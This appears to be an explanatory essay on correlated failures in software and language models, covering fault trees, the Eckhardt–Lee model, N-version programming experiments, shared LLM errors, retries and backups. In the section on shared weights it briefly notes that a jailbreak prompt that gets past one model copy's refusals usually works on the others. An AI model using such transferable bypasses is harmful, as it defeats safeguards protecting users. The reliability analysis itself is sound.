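A fault tree assigns each component one failure probability, which would be 1% per demand for each of Systems A, B and C. That is enough to assess a single demand on an untested model. To assess a month of use or the value of a backup, an analyst also needs to know whether failures occur together.

### A hundred demands on one model

Suppose a customer puts 100 demands to one model, each with a fresh input from the operational profile.

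| System | Expected failures | Chance of at least one | Chance of five or more | Variance of the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 63% | 0.3% | 0.99 |
| B | 1 | 63% | 0.3% | 0.99 |
| C | 1 | 10% | 9.8% | 9.9 |

In Systems A and B, each demand fails independently with probability 1%, so the chance of at least one failure in 100 demands is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. In System C, only a bad model fails, and the model has a 10% chance of being bad. A bad model is almost certain to fail at least once in 100 demands, so the chance of at least one failure is about 10%.

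The variance for A and B is 100 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.99. For C, the average count is 10 after a bad run and 0 after a good one, and this difference contributes 0.1 × 0.9 × 10² = 9. A bad model's count also has a variance of 100 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 9, which adds 0.9 when weighted by the one-in-ten chance of a bad model.

The best system depends on what the customer can tolerate. If one failure would end a contract, C is the safest choice. A firm that can correct three or four mistakes by hand, but not ten, is better off with A or B.

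Real inputs also repeat. If all 100 demands bring the same input, System B behaves as before, but Systems A and C now have a 1% chance of failing all 100 times and otherwise never fail. All three systems still average one failure, but the variance for A and C is 99. A company whose customers send in the same few forms every week is closer to this case than to the one in the table.

### Retries and backups

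A retry sends the same input to the same model again. In System B, both attempts fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01, so a retry after every failure cuts the failure rate from 1% to 0.01%. In Systems A and C, the retry always fails too, and the rate stays at 1%.

The figure for B is right only if somebody notices every failure. If a checker misses one failure in ten, the rate is 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 0.01%, or about 0.11%, and nearly all the remaining failures are ones the checker missed.

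Developers often use one language model to judge another's answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, simulated this by using one model's answers as the answer key for others, so a wrong answer counted as correct whenever the judge had made the same mistake. This method overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same company.

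A backup is a second program that handles the same demand. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two examples. On the Airbus A310, two programs control the slats and flaps, and the system disconnects if their outputs differ by more than a set threshold for long enough. In a Swedish railway system, the signals turn red if the outputs of two programs differ. If only one program is wrong, the service just stops, so the dangerous case is when both are wrong.

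Suppose the backup model comes from a new run of the same training recipe. The two models fail together on 1% of demands in System A, 0.01% in System B and 0.1% in System C. Multiplying their failure rates would give 0.01% for System C too.

### Coinciding failures in the Eckhardt–Lee model

The 0.1% follows from the model of programs as random draws that Eckhardt and Lee (1985) set out in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. For neural networks, the difficulty θ(x) of an input is the average of p(x, w) over training runs. Two programs from separate draws both fail on x with probability θ(x)², so over all inputs

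P(both fail) = Σₓ Q(x) · θ(x)² = R² + variance of θ(x) over inputs

In System C, θ(x) is 0.1 on a tenth of inputs and 0 on the rest, so the sum is 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001. Independence would give only R² = 0.0001, and the variance of θ(x) adds the other 0.0009. The two models' failures are correlated even though their training runs don't influence each other. If one model fails, the input must come from the tenth where θ(x) is 0.1, so the other model has a 10% chance of failing instead of the overall 1%.

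Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each lands tails 40% of the time, and under another 60%. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time rather than 25%.

Eckhardt and Lee prove that failures are independent only if θ(x) is the same for all inputs that occur in use. System B meets this condition, but they thought that real software rarely would. A low average failure rate does not make failures independent. In one of their examples, 99% of inputs never make any program fail, no input makes more than 10% of programs fail, and the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would fail on fewer than one input in a billion. With the θ(x) in the example, reaching that rate takes seventeen programs.

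Adding programs can even increase the failure rate. On an input that 60% of programs get wrong, a majority vote among three fails 65% of the time, and this rate approaches 100% as the number of voters grows. Extra training runs would gradually eliminate System C's failures, because at least nine runs in ten are right on any input, but they would never help System A.

These figures are averages over the programs that might be drawn. Two particular programs could fail on entirely different inputs and never fail together. In System C, there is a 1% chance that both models in a pair are bad. Such a pair fails together on 10% of demands, while all other pairs never fail together.

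The model extends to retries if we split the variance of one attempt's score by source:

Var(score) = variance over inputs of θ(x) + average over inputs of the variance of p(x, w) between training runs + average of p(x, w) · (1 − p(x, w))

| System | Inputs | Training runs | Sampling | Attempt and retry both fail | Two separately trained models both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0099 | 0 | 0 | 1% | 1% |
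| B | 0 | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| C | 0.0009 | 0.009 | 0 | 1% | 0.1% |

The parts add up to 0.0099 in every row. A retry redraws only the samples, so both attempts fail with probability R² plus the parts for inputs and training runs. Using a separately trained model also redraws the weights, so both models fail with probability R² plus the part for inputs.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

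In N-version programming, several teams write the same program, all versions run at once, and a voter takes the majority output. Some engineers had hoped that programs written by separate people would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this with students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine. The students worked separately from one specification and wrote 27 programs that decide from simulated radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor missile.

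Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers drew a different set for each one because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them. They then ran the programs on a million random inputs and compared all 241 outputs with those of a reference program.

Each program was very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If failures were independent, the individual failure rates would give about 126 such inputs, which is 100 standard deviations lower. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

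About half of the 45 faults occurred in more than one program. For example, the programs had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which is true if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student handled only one of these cases. This mistake made one program fail on 231 inputs, including all 37 inputs on which it made another program fail. Every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities, so separate teaching had not prevented them.

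Knight and Leveson warned that the result held for one application and short programs, and that N-version programming might still work with more versions. Most of the programmers were students with little work experience, although the most experienced real-time programmer also wrote several of the shared faults. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the researchers accused these critics of making inaccurate statements about it.

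Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They combined five agent programs, 23 language models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, each of which wrote one program. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 tests, and 27 never failed on the million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

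Most of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. This mistake appeared in programs from different companies' models and in all three languages.

Majority voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 per program to 131 per group of three. The published figures fit a cluster of 18 programs that all failed on the same 419 inputs. Any group with at least two programs from the cluster would then fail on all 419, and 5,406 of the 17,296 possible groups have at least two, which gives an average of 131. If the failures had been independent, the average would have been about 0.3, a reduction by a factor of more than a thousand instead of three.

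### Shared mistakes between language models

Much of the recent evidence comes from multiple-choice tests, which make it easy to see whether two models made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues studied published answers from 71 models on 14,042 questions and from 349 models on 12,032 questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time in the set of 71 models and 42% in the set of 349. Random choice among the wrong options would give 33% and 13%. Agreement was higher for models from the same company and for more accurate models, even when the accurate models came from different companies and had different designs.

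These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong. The designer of a two-program comparison can use them to estimate how often a double failure would go unnoticed, but not how often double failures happen.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law*, a 2026 benchmark, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. A vote can be less accurate than its best member just because weaker members outvote it, but 15 independent voters who were each right 70% of the time would reach 95%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote can't identify which one.

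Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and reports an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. At that correlation, averaging three forecasts with equally large errors would cut the error variance by only 15%, compared with 67% if the errors were independent. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, although that range comes from other research. Some correlation is unavoidable, since an unlikely event surprises every forecaster.

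Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to choose models that make different mistakes. They ran 38 models five times on every question of ten benchmarks and measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer, beyond what their accuracy and how tempting each wrong answer was would explain. A score of 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum.

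Two models' answers to unrelated, open-ended prompts modestly predicted their shared failures. A file-compression program compressed each pair's answers together, which saves more space when the texts have more patterns in common. The average score for shared failures was 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar texts and 0.086 for the least similar. Similarity of meaning, a more common measure, showed almost no such trend. After adjusting for ability and meaning, the rank correlation between text difference and shared failures was about −0.2. Even the most different pairs made the same mistakes more often than chance.

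Voting on computer code has the same limits. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), 12 models wrote programs for 224 contest problems. The average program was fully correct 88% of the time, and a vote among five programs was correct 91% of the time. This gain was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given. The share fell to 24% when all five programs came from one model.

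Groups of programs from one model were still correct more often (94%) than mixed groups (91%), presumably because the strongest models contributed most of the programs that passed an initial screening. On this evidence, choosing a better model matters more than mixing models. The programs failed together more often on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size, than on ordinary inputs. The researchers had dropped problems that nearly all or hardly any programs solved, so the figures may not hold for everyday programming.

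### One set of weights in many places

Chatbot providers usually serve thousands of customers from copies of one set of weights. A fault in the weights is therefore a common-cause failure, in which several components fail at once for the same reason.

Suppose 1,000 customers each make one demand on a System C model. If all of them use the same weights, there is a 90% chance of no failures and a 10% chance of about 100 failures. If each customer had a separately trained model, there would be about ten failures, and more than 20 would be very unlikely. The expected number of failures is ten in both cases, but an insurer that covered all 1,000 customers would need much larger reserves for the shared model.

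Nuclear analysts face the same problem with protection systems that run identical software in four separate divisions of a plant. *Quantification of reactor protection system software reliability* (Bäckström, Holmberg and colleagues, 2014) represents the loss of every unit with the same system software as a single event in the fault tree, with one probability. It lists three triggers that could set off a hidden fault in several units at once. The units may have run for the same length of time (as with the Patriot's clock), received the same corrupt message, or processed exactly the same sequence of signals.

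Identical signals are the most important trigger for neural networks. Copies of one model fail together when they receive similar inputs, for instance after a government agency changes the layout of a form that thousands of companies process. An attacker can cause such failures deliberately, since a prompt that gets past one copy's refusals will usually work on the others.

Bäckström and colleagues studied a software platform in use at more than 60 nuclear-related plants and found no common-cause failure in its operating record. But they could not use the record to estimate how often a fault in the application software would stop a protective function from acting, because no plant had yet needed the function. The reliability of a language model's safety behaviour is similarly hard to estimate from a long record of ordinary conversations, because few of them test it.

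Risk analysts often summarise shared causes with a beta factor (β), the fraction of a component's failures that its partner shares. If one component fails with probability p, both fail with probability of about β · p. For a model and an identical copy that receive the same input, β is 1 in Systems A and C, and 0.01 in System B, the value for independent failures. With a separately trained partner, β stays at 1 for A and falls to 0.1 for C. Bao, Shorthill and colleagues (2022) include a modified version of the method for software in *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment*. They call diversity the main defence against common-cause failure, but warn that it makes a system more complex and may not address every shared cause.

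Servers can also be a shared cause of failure. Suppose one server in 100 garbles every answer. If a retry returns to the same server, as follow-up requests tended to in Anthropic's routing fault, the failure rate after the retry stays at 1%. If the retry goes to a server chosen at random, the rate falls to 0.01%. In a risk model, serving variation therefore acts like sampling when requests meet independent server states, and like a shared blind spot when they meet the same one.

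### Keeping an unknown rate apart from chance

In 1981, Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick proposed "probability of frequency" as a way to express risk when the rate of an event is uncertain. The frequency is how often the event would happen over a long series of demands, and it represents chance. A probability distribution over possible frequencies represents what the analyst knows. An untested System C model has two possible frequencies, 0 and 10%, while System B has only one, 1%, if its rate is known.

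Analysts can simulate this with two loops. The outer loop draws a frequency from the distribution, and the inner loop uses that frequency for all of one model's demands. For System C, a thousand passes through the outer loop with 100 demands each would give about 900 models with no failures and 100 models with about ten failures each. A program that drew a new frequency for every demand would give the right average of one failure per model, but its counts would look like those of A and B.

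Uncertainty about a failure rate also affects the risk that a retry fails. Suppose System B's failure rate is unknown but equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, for an average of 1%. Both attempts share the same unknown rate, so the probability that both fail is (0.001² + 0.019²)/2, or about 0.018%. Multiplying 1% by 1% would give 0.01%, understating the risk by almost half. The algebra is the same as Eckhardt and Lee's, with uncertainty about the rate in place of variation between inputs.

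### What recent calculations merge or leave out

Pai's fault tree for aircraft braking includes only the randomness of inputs, which suits a network that always gives the same output for the same image. It uses a single miss rate of 2 in 10,000 per sign, averaged over all the signs that aircraft meet. If the misses come from a few signs that the network never recognises, an aircraft that passes one of them on a daily four-hour flight will lose the warning every day. That aircraft has one loss per four flight hours, 250 times the tolerated rate of one per thousand flight hours, even though the average over all aircraft is within the target.

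Jones and colleagues forecast rare behaviour by giving each query its own probability of an unwanted answer, which separates the randomness of inputs from that of sampling. To find the probability of at least one such answer, they multiply the queries' probabilities of not producing one and subtract the product from 1. This is correct if each query gets fresh random draws. The weights are fixed, so the forecast applies only to the tested model, and a new pretraining run would need a new forecast.

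A safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use) has the same limit if it rests on tests of one model. It supports a claim about R(w) for that release but gives little evidence about R, the average for the recipe.

The experiments with groups of models mix several sources of randomness. Ron and colleagues ran each configuration once, so two of their programs may differ because of the model, the language or random sampling, and they acknowledge that another run would change the exact counts. Nogueira and colleagues drew five programs per combination of model, language and prompt, which lets them compare groups from one model with mixed groups. But models from different companies differ in data, design and seeds at the same time, so a developer can't use these results to estimate how much a second training run of the same recipe would help as a backup.

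Merging the sources of randomness matters most when a benchmark score goes into a risk model as a probability per attempt. If an AI model completes 30% of a set of hacking tasks on the first try, its pass@5 (the share of tasks it completes at least once in five tries) could be anything from 30% to 83%, so a risk model of the attack needs pass@5 as well as the average score.

### Evidence for each part

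The evidence a customer needs most is from tests on fresh inputs from the operational profile. These tests measure R(w) for the model in use, including the effects of sampling and the servers, and the customer does not need to know which source caused each failure. Once the tests have found some failures, a few small experiments can identify their source.

Suppose 3,000 fresh inputs produce 30 failures, a rate of 1%, and the tester reruns each failed input ten times. All 300 reruns fail if the model comes from System A, but only about three fail if it comes from System B, in which case retries are worth building into the product. To narrow the estimate of the failure rate, the tester should try new inputs instead of rerunning old ones.

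To find out whether the failures come from the recipe or from one unlucky run, the developer has to train again and give the new model the same 30 inputs. If the recipe is System A's, the new model will fail on all of them. If it is System C's and the first run was a bad one, the new model has a 90% chance of passing on all of them. If the new model fails too, the developer can't yet tell the two systems apart and can train a third to check. Estimating the share of bad runs takes many more runs, since even 20 runs of System C's recipe have a 12% chance of including no bad one.

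A designer who wants to rely on a backup can skip these distinctions and test the two models together, giving both the same fresh inputs and counting how often they both fail. By the usual rule for failure-free tests, if 3,000 inputs produce no joint failure, the designer can be 95% confident that the models fail together on fewer than 1 in 1,000 inputs. Lowering that bound to 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 inputs without a joint failure. Multiplying the two models' separate failure rates would require far fewer tests, but the result is valid only if every input is equally difficult.

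This test also works for the largest models, which nobody trains twice, because the backup can come from another developer. The test has to use the inputs the pair will receive, including the edge cases on which Nogueira and colleagues found the strongest correlation. The tester has to restart the count whenever either developer releases a new version.
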